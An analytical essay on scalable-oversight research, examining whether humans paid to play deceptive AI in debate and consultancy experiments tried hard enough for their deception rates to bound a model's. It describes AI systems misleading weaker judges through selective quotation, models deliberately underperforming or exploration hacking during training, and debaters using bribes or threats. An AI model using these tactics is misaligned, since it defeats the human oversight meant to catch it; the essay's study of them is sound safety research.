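# Are human stand-ins for deceptive AI trying hard enough to be informative?

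## What is a human stand-in for a deceptive AI?

A human stand-in for a deceptive AI is a person who plays an AI system that knows the right answer to a question but argues for a wrong one. A less informed person, the judge, reads the argument and tries to work out what is true. Researchers run these experiments to find out whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, including systems that try to mislead them.

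One such exchange, from New York University in 2023, concerned a science fiction story called "The Cool War". In the story a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The stand-in, who had the whole text, had to argue that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge saw only the passages that the stand-in chose to quote. The stand-in kept returning to a line that suits the wrong answer very well, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." When the judge asked what someone on the other side would point to, the stand-in conceded that the Cubans are later caught with a cache of arms, but called that a tough sell. The stand-in left out that the Cubans complain of being framed by "a fat little Russian", and that Pashkov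 had dropped their invoice in a stolen car. After eleven turns the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 percent confidence, while remarking that "evidence could be being hidden here".

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) chose this transcript as an illustration in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, so it doesn't show how often such deception works. Beside it they printed another session on the same question, in which a second person argued for the right answer and quoted the passages about the framing and the invoice. The judge in that session finished 99 percent sure of the right answer.

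### Why the expert has to be able to mislead

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate the outputs and pushing the system towards whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on work at OpenAI in late 2019, compared the situation to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to be lazy and wrong in ways the layperson will not notice. An AI system could mislead its raters without malice because, as Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best.

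Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. It is difficult because, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. To test a method for this, someone in the experiment has to argue for the wrong answer. If every expert told the truth, a judge who believed everything would get every question right, and the test could not distinguish good supervision from gullibility.

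An oversight protocol is a procedure that a weaker judge, either a person or a model, uses to check the claims of a better-informed expert. Two protocols come up throughout this literature.

In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers before the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because an agent raises the passport problem, the judge only has to follow the argument.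 The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and *AI safety via debate* states that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

They also gave an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A fast algorithm H replaces the judge, taking a question q and some statements and returning yes or no. With one expert, who supplies a statement x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) returns yes". These questions make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With an opponent who replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) returns yes". Each further round adds a layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play at any competitive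 game of limited length. The result assumes that the honest side always finds the reply that exposes a flaw and that the liar always finds the best possible lie, and we shouldn't expect either from people paid by the hour.

Experiments with people depart from the original game in a few ways. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers, so one debater always defended a wrong one. They let the judge question the debaters between turns. They also dropped the rule that a debater caught lying must lose, because honest people misread stories too.

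Consultancy has only one expert. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. The consultant is assigned either the right or the wrong answer to defend, with equal probability, and the judge decides whether to believe the case. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the consultant twice as much space per turn as each debater. They meant it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which the expert is dishonest half the time. With no opponent to bring up the invoice in the stolen car, the judge has to uncover it alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an ordinary user reviewing one model's answer is in roughly the same position.

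### The hidden story

To score a judge, researchers need questions with known answers that the expert can work out and the judge cannot. Most of the experiments with human stand-ins took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built to test language models on long texts. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and many are mid-twentieth-century science fiction stories. Each question has four answer options.

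Pang and colleagues had two groups of readers check the questions. The first group had unlimited time with the text, and the second had 40 seconds to skim or search it and five more to choose an answer. Questions that were clear to the first group but that most of the second group got wrong went into a "hard" subset, which makes up half of the 6,737 questions. New readers with unlimited time, voting by majority, still got 89 percent of the hard questions right. The first group also marked the most tempting wrong option, called the best distractor.

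That last item was very useful for studying deception. Michael and colleagues kept only two of the four options: the right answer and the wrong one that readers had most often marked as the best distractor. This left a choice between a true answer and a plausible false one. They used only hard questions that all the unhurried readers had agreed on and that needed more than a sentence or two of context, since a single quotation might otherwise settle the argument.

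The judge could not see the story. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge was almost no help, so in 91 percent of the debates the judge's starting probability was between 45 and 55 percent. In each round the two debaters together could show at most about 1.8 percent of an average story, in quotations that the software marked as verbatim. The judge could trust only these quotations. The judge's position is meant to resemble that of someone questioning a system that has absorbed far more than any person could read.

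The resemblance only goes so far. A stand-in with a story knows something the judge cannot look up, but does not reason or persuade better than the judge as a matter of course, and an advanced AI might do both. Michael and colleagues listed this among the limits of their results. The OpenAI team tried hidden texts too, and moved to short physics puzzles because those turn on concepts that confuse the judge. (One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays put when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.)

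### Why people took the machine's part

In 2019, Irving and Askell judged that real debate in natural language was well beyond the AI of the day, and that research on the human side of the problem should not wait for it. They proposed replacing the two machine debaters with people and keeping the human judge. They based this on the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly operates what looks like a working machine, but in their version everyone would know the debaters were people. Because such an experiment needs no machine learning, they addressed the paper to social scientists.

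They wrote that the question is whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. An experimenter who picked debaters at random might find that honesty wins, and miss that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Training the debaters, letting them practise against each other and keeping the winners would all help, but wouldn't settle whether there is a better lie that nobody has found.

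They also worried that people may perform badly "either out of inclination or ability", and that this does the most damage when it affects only the lying. If the honest debater tries their best and the dishonest one doesn't, the honest debater wins and the experimenter draws the wrong conclusion. They especially doubted that subject experts would lie well. Lawyers, politicians and philosophers may have practice at building a misleading but consistent story, but physicists are trained to try to tell the truth.

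A purely human weakness can decide the result, as in a small game Irving and Askell devised. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, one of them lies about which it is, and the judge sees a single pixel from each at the end. In informal play the honest side usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because people find it hard to lie quickly and a machine might not. They were therefore wary of running the full experiment without more careful design.

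AI models can now argue in place of people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant, and recruited 507 people only as judges. The earlier results still depend on how people behaved when paid to deceive.

### Who the stand-ins were

Calling all of these people "crowdworkers", as is common, hides who did what. On Upwork, clients interview and hire individual freelancers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, large numbers of mostly anonymous workers do short tasks for small sums. Two experiments by an overlapping New York University team used these sites differently. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), Upwork freelancers wrote one argument for each answer and Mechanical Turk workers judged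 them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelancers added counter-arguments, and the judges also came from Upwork.

| Experiment | Who argued for the wrong answer | Who judged | What the judge could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Contractors at OpenAI | Mechanical Turk workers at first, then more carefully chosen judges | The question and the debate |
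| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 14 freelance writers from Upwork | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Arguments, quotations, and the story for 90 seconds |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers from Upwork | 16 people from Upwork, the better half of a trial group | Arguments, quotations, and the story for up to five minutes |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly university debaters | The same pool of people | Arguments and quotations only |

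The Mechanical Turk workers in these experiments were shown the deceptive arguments and did not write them. Their motivation is a separate problem. The OpenAI team stopped relying on them after finding that they tried to finish as fast as possible.

The writers were a more select group. For the one-turn experiment, 112 freelancers applied, 24 completed a paid trial, and the 14 best got the job. They were odd stand-ins for a deceptive AI in one respect, because they were told to be convincing but not told, while writing, which of the two answers was correct. They had read the story, so they could presumably tell most of the time whether they were lying.

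Michael and colleagues sought out competitive debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. All the participants both debated and judged.

All this selection addresses debaters' ability much more than their inclination, the other half of Irving and Askell's worry. They discussed money as a way to find suitable debaters, suggesting that a well-funded field could spend heavily on the search or make the experiments interesting enough to attract volunteers. It is harder to pay people in a way that makes them look for the best possible lie. The AI they stand in for would pursue its aim with all the ability it has. A hired person works for a wage, may dislike lying, and has little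 reason to reread a story for a better deception if a passable one earns about the same. Michael and colleagues conceded that their dishonest debaters might "give up too easily", which might explain some of the judges' success.

The deception rate is the share of cases in which the judge picks the wrong answer that someone argued for. A low rate may mean that the protocol is good at exposing lies, or that the people telling them did not try very hard.

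## When would people's success at deceiving set an upper limit on a model's?

In the New York University experiment, skilled debaters who had the whole story in front of them played dishonest consultants, and they got the judge to choose their wrong answer only 40 percent of the time. Concluding that a model would do no better requires several assumptions about the debaters, the model and the judges, and some of them are hard to believe.

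### What to compare the rate with

A judge can pick a wrong answer without being deceived, so the deception rate should be compared with a baseline, which is how often the judge would pick the same wrong answer with no deceiver present. The rise over the baseline is the deception rate minus the baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael used a baseline of 50 percent, since a judge with two options and no information can only guess.

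Judges were wrong about 40 percent of the time with dishonest consultants, 10 points less than if they had guessed, presumably because the consultants had to quote real passages and answer questions. But judges did better still with honest consultants. They were right in 74 percent of all the human consultancies, so if half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88 percent of the time with those. Replacing an honest consultant with a dishonest one therefore raised the error rate from about 12 percent to 40 percent, or around 28 points.

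Some wrong verdicts come from flawed questions rather than deception. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters to rate the official answers afterwards, and estimated from the ratings that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5 percent, because some questions were arguable or plainly mistaken. Judges in the human debates were wrong 16 percent of the time, and flawed questions may account for up to 7.5 points of that.

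The rate also misses anything a deceiver achieves without changing the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that an expert can defend the right answer and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them. An expert who used that freedom to steer the judge on another matter would have a deception rate of zero.

### The inequality

Write d(w) for the deception rate that a group of people reach in a given protocol at pay w, where w stands for the whole scheme of wages, bonuses and prizes. Write d(max) for the best rate the same people could reach if they did everything they were capable of. Then, by definition,

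d(w) ≤ d(max).

An experiment with human stand-ins establishes this much and no more. Even this holds for the true rates, which the measured ones only approximate. (If about half of the 96 human consultancies were dishonest, chance alone puts a margin of roughly 14 points on either side of the 40 percent.)

Now let m be the rate a model would reach in the same protocol. The human result is an upper bound on the model if m ≤ d(w). Two premises would get us there:

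- Effort: d(w) = d(max).
- Ability: d(max) ≥ m.

Together, the two premises give m ≤ d(max) = d(w). If the effort premise fails, the model's rate could lie anywhere up to d(max), which nobody has measured. If the ability premise fails, the model could deceive more often than people can at their best. If neither premise holds, the human figure shows only that people can fool these judges at least this often.

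If people are much better deceivers than the model, their success rate may set an upper limit on the model's even when they try half-heartedly. That was so in 2023, when GPT-4, playing the dishonest consultant, fooled the judges only 13 percent of the time. But Michael and colleagues had to run the model to find this out, and then they no longer needed the human figure as a bound on GPT-4. They suspected that GPT-4 lied badly partly because its training had rewarded honesty, or because they hadn't worked hard enough on the prompt. Models have since outdone paid people at misleading.

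### Four conditions

AI developers face a similar problem when they hire people to attack a model's safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would make such tests err on the side of caution. The testers should be more competent than the people they stand in for, have at least the same access and resources, and have good incentives to succeed. An oversight experiment needs all of this, plus judges like the ones the model would face.

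Effort is the hardest condition to check. Clymer and colleagues worry that testers may work for the developer, own shares in it, or get bored and stop looking for new attacks. A transcript shows little sign of a liar's boredom. If an honest debater makes a mistake, anyone with the story can point to the passage they should have quoted. A dishonest debater's mistake is harder to show, as Michael and colleagues explain, because one has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest side would have failed to answer it.

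The condition still applies when the debaters are models. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that training a model through debate can put an upper bound on the share of its outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. One check they propose is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back. They say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measured how debate results change as models become more capable, assumes that both debaters "will faithfully engage".

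Clymer and colleagues can easily find testers with enough ability, because the testers stand in for novices and a developer can hire experts. Oversight researchers may not be able to hire anyone good enough, because the systems they want to learn about may argue better than any person. Barnes and colleagues defined a positive result as a debate format that works reliably on the hardest questions against "the most devious dishonest debating strategies we can throw at it". If a format seemed to work, they planned to try to break it with more debates, harder questions, outside testers and a bounty. This would bring d(w) closer to d(max), but it can't raise d(max) to the level of a model that lies better than people do.

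Giving the stand-in the full text provides the same information a model would have, but matching the available strategies is harder. A slow reply can give a human liar away, so the software in the New York experiment showed the judge neither debater's speech until both had arrived. A model might also try things that a person in its place would not. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility of bribes and threats, which the debater need not be able to carry out as long as the judge believes them. A student debating among colleagues is unlikely to threaten the judge. Researchers could forbid threats, but then the upper limit would apply only to models that obey the rule.

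How often deception succeeds depends as much on the judges as on the deceivers. In the New York experiment, the two best judges decided 36 human debates between them and were right every time, so a rate measured with one pool of judges may not carry over to another. The rate also depends on what the judges expect. A judge in a consultancy experiment knows that the expert is lying half the time, whereas someone using a mostly reliable assistant expects the truth.

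In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied that second situation. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw answers from GPT-4, knew that it was usually but not always right, and could check its claims online. After doing their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, although GPT-4 wasn't trying to deceive them. If trusting judges are easier to fool than wary ones, a deception rate measured with wary judges will be too low, however good the stand-ins are.

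### Why a failure tells us more than a pass

Suppose researchers will tolerate a deception rate of at most t. If the rate they observe, d(w), is above t, the protocol has failed. The rate at maximum effort, d(max), is then above t too, because trying harder wouldn't have made people less successful at deceiving. To conclude that the protocol would also fail against a model, we need only assume that the model can lie as well as people who weren't trying their hardest. If d(w) is below t, d(max) could be above or below t.

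*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to Google DeepMind's tests of its safeguards. If the company's own testers get through, the safeguards need strengthening, but their failure is weaker evidence that the safeguards are good enough, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. The paper proposes giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

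When deceivers are half-hearted, a protocol's failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protocol is equally likely to be sound or weak, and that a sound one passes its test 95 percent of the time. A weak one passes 10 percent of the time if the deceivers try their hardest, and 70 percent of the time if they are half-hearted. A pass against deceivers who try their hardest raises the chance that the protocol is sound from 50 to about 90 percent. A pass against half-hearted ones raises it only to 58 percent, while a failure against them lowers it to 14 percent.

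Irving and Askell anticipated this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggesting that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one.

### Debate, where the honest side can slack too

In a debate, the deceiver's success rate also depends on the effort of the honest debater, who works for the same wage and can get just as bored. Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in their human debates and found that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46 percent of them. In 21 percent, a debater had failed to respond to the other side.

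Let D(h, l) be the deception rate when the honest debater makes effort h and the liar makes effort l, with 1 for full effort. The rate rises with l and falls with h. The gap between the full-effort rate and the measured one splits into two parts:

D(1, 1) − D(h, l) = [D(1, 1) − D(1, l)] + [D(1, l) − D(h, l)].

The first bracketed term is the amount that the liar's slack hides, and it is zero or positive. The second comes from the honest debater's slack and is zero or negative. Their sum can have either sign, even when both sides slack equally.

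For example, suppose each debater gets one hour per question on 100 questions. Judges pick the wrong answer on 15 of them, so the protocol looks quite good. But 40 of the questions allow a subtler lie that no reply within the length limit can expose, and nobody finds it in one hour because it takes three hours to construct. If each debater gets three hours, the liar wins all 40 of those questions, and judges still pick the wrong answer on 15 percent of the other 60, which is 9 more. The true error rate is 49 percent, and the one-hour limit hid the protocol's weakness even though it applied equally to both debaters.

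Another protocol might have judges go wrong on 49 of 100 questions when each debater gets one hour. On 40 of those questions, the honest debater loses because the decisive passage is buried so deep in the text that finding it takes three hours. Judges also go wrong on 9 of the other 60. The dishonest debater would find no better lies with more time. With three hours each, the honest debater finds the passage and judges go wrong on only 15 of the 100 questions, so equal slack hid the protocol's strength.

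An experimenter who sees only the one-hour results would choose the wrong protocol. So a failure is less conclusive in debate than in consultancy. Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help judges, but this may be because the honest arguments were too weak. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* makes the related point that the stronger of two imperfect debaters can win even from a position that favours the weaker one.

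Michael and colleagues expected dishonest debaters to improve along with honest ones, but hoped that greater skill would help the honest side more. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates between copies of GPT-4 and 84 percent of debates between people. In consultancy, they were right 80 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 74 percent with people. This pattern is encouraging for debate, but neither difference between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant, and Michael and colleagues called for further tests.

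Irving and Askell suggested settling for relative results, because a finding that one format beats another may hold up better in future than an absolute accuracy. I think that is right, but slack can still distort a comparison unless it affects both formats about equally.

### Comparing the reward for truth with the reward for lying

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. If the expert can choose which answer to defend, even a judge who believes everything the expert says scores very well, because current models mostly choose the right answer. They think what matters for training is whether the expert gets a higher reward for telling the truth.

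Their measure is the agent score difference. Run the protocol once with the expert arguing for the true answer, and let p(true) be the probability that the judge ends up giving to that answer. Run it again with the expert arguing for the false answer, and let p(false) be the probability that the judge gives to the false one. Then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29, and the expert does better by telling the truth. A negative difference would mean that the expert does better by lying. The two probabilities needn't add up to one, because they come from separate runs. The measure also requires no assumption about how often an expert would lie, whereas ordinary consultancy assumes it is half the time.

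They tried it on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the experts, some with a calculator. They used a version based on squared errors to avoid infinite values. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge scored 1.24 with no expert, so by this measure consultancy was worse than having no expert.

Effort also affects the agent score difference, because p(false) depends on how well the expert lies. If the expert in the example could have reached 0.85 with a better lie, the difference would drop from 0.29 to −0.06, and a protocol that seemed to reward honesty would actually reward deception. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge's accuracy, so low effort by the honest side distorts it too.

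To get full effort from the debaters, Sudhir and colleagues told them in the prompt that the whole experiment would be invalid unless they argued as well as they possibly could. They acknowledge that their results assume current models can simulate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". That assumption may be too generous. In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) caution that a model told to defend a wrong answer may do it poorly, particularly after training that rewarded it for being truthful.

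The New York consultancies show how much this could matter, if we use the share of verdicts won in place of the judge's probabilities. Human consultants won the judge over about 88 percent of the time when honest and 40 percent when dishonest, a difference of about 0.8 in natural logs. For GPT-4 the shares were 74 and 13 percent, a difference of about 1.7. The protocol was the same in both cases, and it seems to reward honesty twice as strongly with GPT-4 mainly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judge.

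## What were freelance writers paid to defend wrong answers, and was it enough?

In the first of New York University's two 2022 studies, freelance writers earned 50 cents each time a judge chose the wrong answer they had defended. In the second, the bonus was 75 cents. The writers also received $18 per story, and in total they made a little over $20 an hour. That was enough to attract experienced writers. Once they had a passable lie, their incentive to keep looking for a better one depended on how much the search would have earned them.

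### The job and the pay

For the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid applicants $36 for a trial. The applicants studied a story with ten model arguments, then read a new story and wrote ten arguments of their own. Two of the researchers scored these on how convincing they were, how useful the quotations were, and how closely a judge would have to read the argument to choose an answer. The writers they hired then worked on up to 26 stories each.

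For each story, a writer read the whole text and defended one answer to each of 11 to 15 questions. About half of the assigned answers were wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters, or roughly 90 words, with one to three short quotations. Mechanical Turk workers then had one to two minutes to pick an answer, and could see both sides' arguments and the story. The writers' bonus for a wrong answer was five times their bonus for a right one because it is harder to write a convincing case for a wrong answer.

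The two-turn study added a round of rebuttals, in which writers saw the arguments from the first study and replied to one side on each question. Parrish and colleagues received 32 proposals for the job and tested 14 people, each of whom wrote 15 counter-arguments for two graders to score. They hired 10 writers according to the main text, but 12 according to the appendix.

| | One turn | Two turns |
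|---|---|---|
| Base pay per story | $18 | $18 |
| Bonus per judge who chose the writer's right answer | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Bonus per judge who chose the writer's wrong answer | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Judges per question | 5 | 3 |
| Average bonus per story | $7.43 | $7.20 |
| Estimated hourly pay after Upwork's fees | $21.04 | Just over $20 |

In both studies, the writers worked in rounds. After each round, they could see how many judges had chosen the answer they defended on each question and use this feedback when writing the next batch.

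In the two-turn study, a writer defending a wrong answer got the 75-cent bonus if they convinced the judge or if the judge abstained. The judge decided after reading both arguments and both rebuttals and then looking at the story for up to five minutes, so a good rebuttal could easily lose for reasons that had nothing to do with its writer.

We can estimate from the average bonus how often the one-turn writers succeeded. They defended 14.2 answers per story on average, so about 7.1 wrong ones and 7.1 right ones, each before five judges. If d is the share of verdicts that went to the wrong answer, the expected bonus per story is

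7.1 × 5 × ($0.50 × d + $0.10 × (1 − d)) = $3.55 + $14.20 × d.

Setting this equal to $7.43 gives a deception rate of about 27 percent. A separate, larger group of judges, whose verdicts did not affect bonuses, chose the wrong answer 28 to 32 percent of the time, depending on the type of question. At a rate of 27 percent, writers earned an average of about 68 cents for each argument for a wrong answer and about 36 cents for each argument for a right one.

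### Advocates who had to guess

Until the feedback came, one-turn writers weren't told whether the answer they were defending was right. To know which bonus applied, they had to work out the right answer from the story.

The writers could usually tell which answer was right, as could the unhurried readers who tested the questions for Pang and colleagues. The writers had two options instead of four, although the researchers had chosen the incorrect one because it was tempting.

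If a writer thinks the assigned answer is wrong with probability q, the writer can expect $0.10 + $0.40 × q for each judge who chooses it. A writer who is 90 percent sure of defending a wrong answer can expect 46 cents per judge, which is nearly the full bonus. A writer who has no idea whether the answer is wrong can expect 30 cents. This uncertainty reduces the expected bonus most on ambiguous questions, which may also be where a lie is most likely to succeed. Parrish and colleagues read a sample of the arguments and found that some questions had one plainly false answer, which put its defender at a strong disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the two sides were more evenly matched.

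Writers who didn't know the right answer may have felt less like liars, since they could half believe the answer they were defending. But not knowing also made them less like the AI system they stood in for. A writer who is unsure may not notice that there is anything to hide, whereas an expert who knows the right answer also knows which passages reveal it and can keep the judge's attention off them.

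### What five more minutes were worth

The marginal incentive is the extra pay a person can expect from a little more effort. Suppose a one-turn writer spends five more minutes on an argument for a wrong answer, and this raises each judge's chance of being misled by 10 percentage points. The writer can then expect an extra

5 × 0.10 × $0.50 = $0.25.

At $21 an hour, five minutes of work is worth $1.75. The writer would do much better to submit the argument as it is and start on the next one.

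Five extra minutes of work would break even only if they raised each judge's chance of being misled by 70 percentage points (5 × 0.70 × $0.50 = $1.75). The writers were already misleading about 27 percent of the judges, so the extra work would have had to fool nearly all of the rest.

In the two-turn study, the same 10-point gain was worth 3 × 0.10 × $0.75, or about 23 cents. Five minutes at $20 an hour were worth $1.67, so the writer needed a gain of 74 points to break even. Both calculations overstate the bonuses relative to hourly pay, because the hourly figures are after Upwork's fees and the bonuses are before them. Deducting the fees from the bonuses too raises the break-even gains to about 85 and 93 points.

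The incentive to improve an argument for a *right* answer was weaker still. A 10-point gain was worth 5 cents in the one-turn study and 6 cents in the two-turn study. Even if it persuaded every judge, such an argument could earn at most 50 cents in the first study and 60 cents in the second, so no improvement could have paid for five minutes of work.

The 10-point gain is an invented number, but Parrish and colleagues measured two things that come close to a return on effort. Judges were 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer for each additional quotation in its support, and 1.2 points more likely for every ten additional words of argument. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, one more quotation was worth about 10 cents to a writer with a wrong answer, which is the price of 18 seconds of their time. To a writer with a right answer it was worth about 2 cents, or four seconds.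 Ten more words for a wrong answer were worth 3 cents, or five seconds. Finding a good quotation in a 5,000-word story takes longer than that, and the writers used 2.4 of the three quotations they were allowed. (The effect may not be causal, since an answer with more support in the story offers more to quote.)

Parrish and colleagues estimated that writers spent an hour on each story. Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a post about his group's one-turn results, put the reading time at about 20 minutes. That leaves about 40 minutes for 14 arguments, or slightly less than three minutes each. Five more minutes per argument would have nearly tripled that time.

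The bonus could still reward improvements that took little time. A one-turn writer who doubled the deception rate, from 27 to 54 percent, would have earned about $4.80 more per story. This was worth doing if it took less than 14 minutes per story, or about two minutes per wrong answer. If a writer spent an hour studying the feedback and became 10 points better at misleading judges, they would earn an extra $25 over the next 100 wrong answers, which is more than the hour was worth. So the writers had some reason to learn tricks that work on any story, but hardly any reason to search each story for the lie that would work best there, though a capable deceiver would do both.

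The calculations above use the writers' average wage as the value of their time. A writer with no other work might accept less, but 25 cents for five minutes is only $3 an hour.

The same laboratory had relied much more on bonuses when it wanted careful reading. To check the QuALITY questions, Pang and colleagues paid people $6.50 to read a passage and answer its 20 questions, plus 50 cents for each question on which they agreed with the majority. The bonuses averaged $8.13, more than half of total pay, compared with 29 percent for the one-turn writers.

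### Reasons to try hard anyway

These writers had several reasons to work harder than the marginal incentive would justify, as people often do. They had won the job in a persuasive writing competition, so the researchers had selected for talent and probably for some enjoyment of the work. At around $25 a story before fees, the full allotment of 26 stories was worth about $650, and a writer who handed in very poor work might have lost the rest of it. Freelancers on Upwork also depend on clients' reviews and hope for further jobs. Bowman called the writers "well-incentivized, skilled". "Skilled" seems fair, and "well-incentivized" is true of the wage as a whole.

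But writers earn good reviews by satisfying the client, and much less than the best possible lie can do that. The researchers could easily tell when an argument was careless or late, but not when a writer had missed a chance to deceive.

Parrish and colleagues did try to check this. They drew four passages at random, and two members of the team scored each argument and counter-argument from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a more convincing or more appropriate argument for the same answer. An argument for a wrong answer could therefore score 10 if nobody could have made a better one. The first-round arguments came from the one-turn study, so the scores cover the writers in both studies.

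| Average score out of 10 | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-argument | 7.9 | 7.1 |

These scores are good evidence against outright carelessness. The raters also judged that 85 percent of the counter-arguments for wrong answers clearly replied to the argument they were meant to rebut, compared with 90 percent for right answers. Writers who wanted only to collect their $18 could have skipped replying to the opposing argument, because the bonus depended only on the judge's choice.

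It is harder to tell whether writers put less effort into the wrong answers. Those answers scored lower, by 0.3 points in the first round and 0.8 in the second, but two raters scoring the same item differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points on average. The lower scores may also have a cause other than effort. A story offers more ways to mislead than to be accurate, as Parrish and colleagues point out, so a rater is more likely to have had a different lie in mind and to mark the writer down for not using it. In the one-turn study, arguments for wrong answers were also about as long as arguments for right ones, so their length gives no sign that writers did more to earn the larger bonus or less because they were reluctant to lie.

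The scores can't show that the writers came close to the best available lie. An average of 7 means that the raters could often think of something better, and when they couldn't, they might not have looked for long. A passage with 10 to 14 questions had 40 to 56 arguments and counter-arguments to score, and nobody was paying the raters to deceive anyone either. If a highly effective lie takes an hour to find, neither the writer nor the rater would have found it.

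Parrish and colleagues also do not report whether the arguments with higher scores misled more judges. Even people who persuade for a living can be bad at predicting what will persuade others. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study of 172 campaign messages, in which people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted the messages' effects no better than members of the public did. The New York raters may have been better at assessing arguments about science fiction, but Parrish and colleagues report no evidence of this.

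Sometimes the writers probably had no good lie to find. In an example that Parrish and colleagues chose at random, the question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry about damaging its passengers and called this "a requirement typical of bounty hunters". A second writer on the same side called the honest argument deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent. But the honest side had already pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and a judge with the text could check that. Another hour's work or a much larger bonus would probably not have made the wrong answer more convincing.

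### Why the arguments did not help

The researchers tested whether debate helps by comparing judges who saw the arguments with judges who saw only the quotations the writers had picked. Both groups could also consult the story for a limited time. Judges of two-turn debates gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the rebuttals. Midway through, the researchers changed the judges' pay so that abstaining paid better unless they were at least 75 percent sure.

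| Share of verdicts that were correct | Quotations only | Quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| One turn, wrong option that tempted hurried readers | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| One turn, wrong option that careful readers found most tempting | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| One turn, wrong option that met both criteria | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Two turns, first verdict | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Two turns, second verdict | 74.8% | 72.2% |
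| Two turns, first verdict, more reason to abstain | 63.3% | 60.6% |
| Two turns, second verdict, more reason to abstain | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The judges were slightly less accurate with arguments than without them in all seven rows. However, the rows are not independent, and none of the differences in the two-turn study was statistically significant. When the judges had more reason to abstain, they were wrong about equally often with and without arguments (13.3 and 13.7 percent), and their accuracy was lower with arguments because they abstained more often. The arguments probably made little or no difference.

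The writers' low marginal incentive to deceive is no reason to dismiss the null result, because half-hearted lying should have made debate look better than it is.

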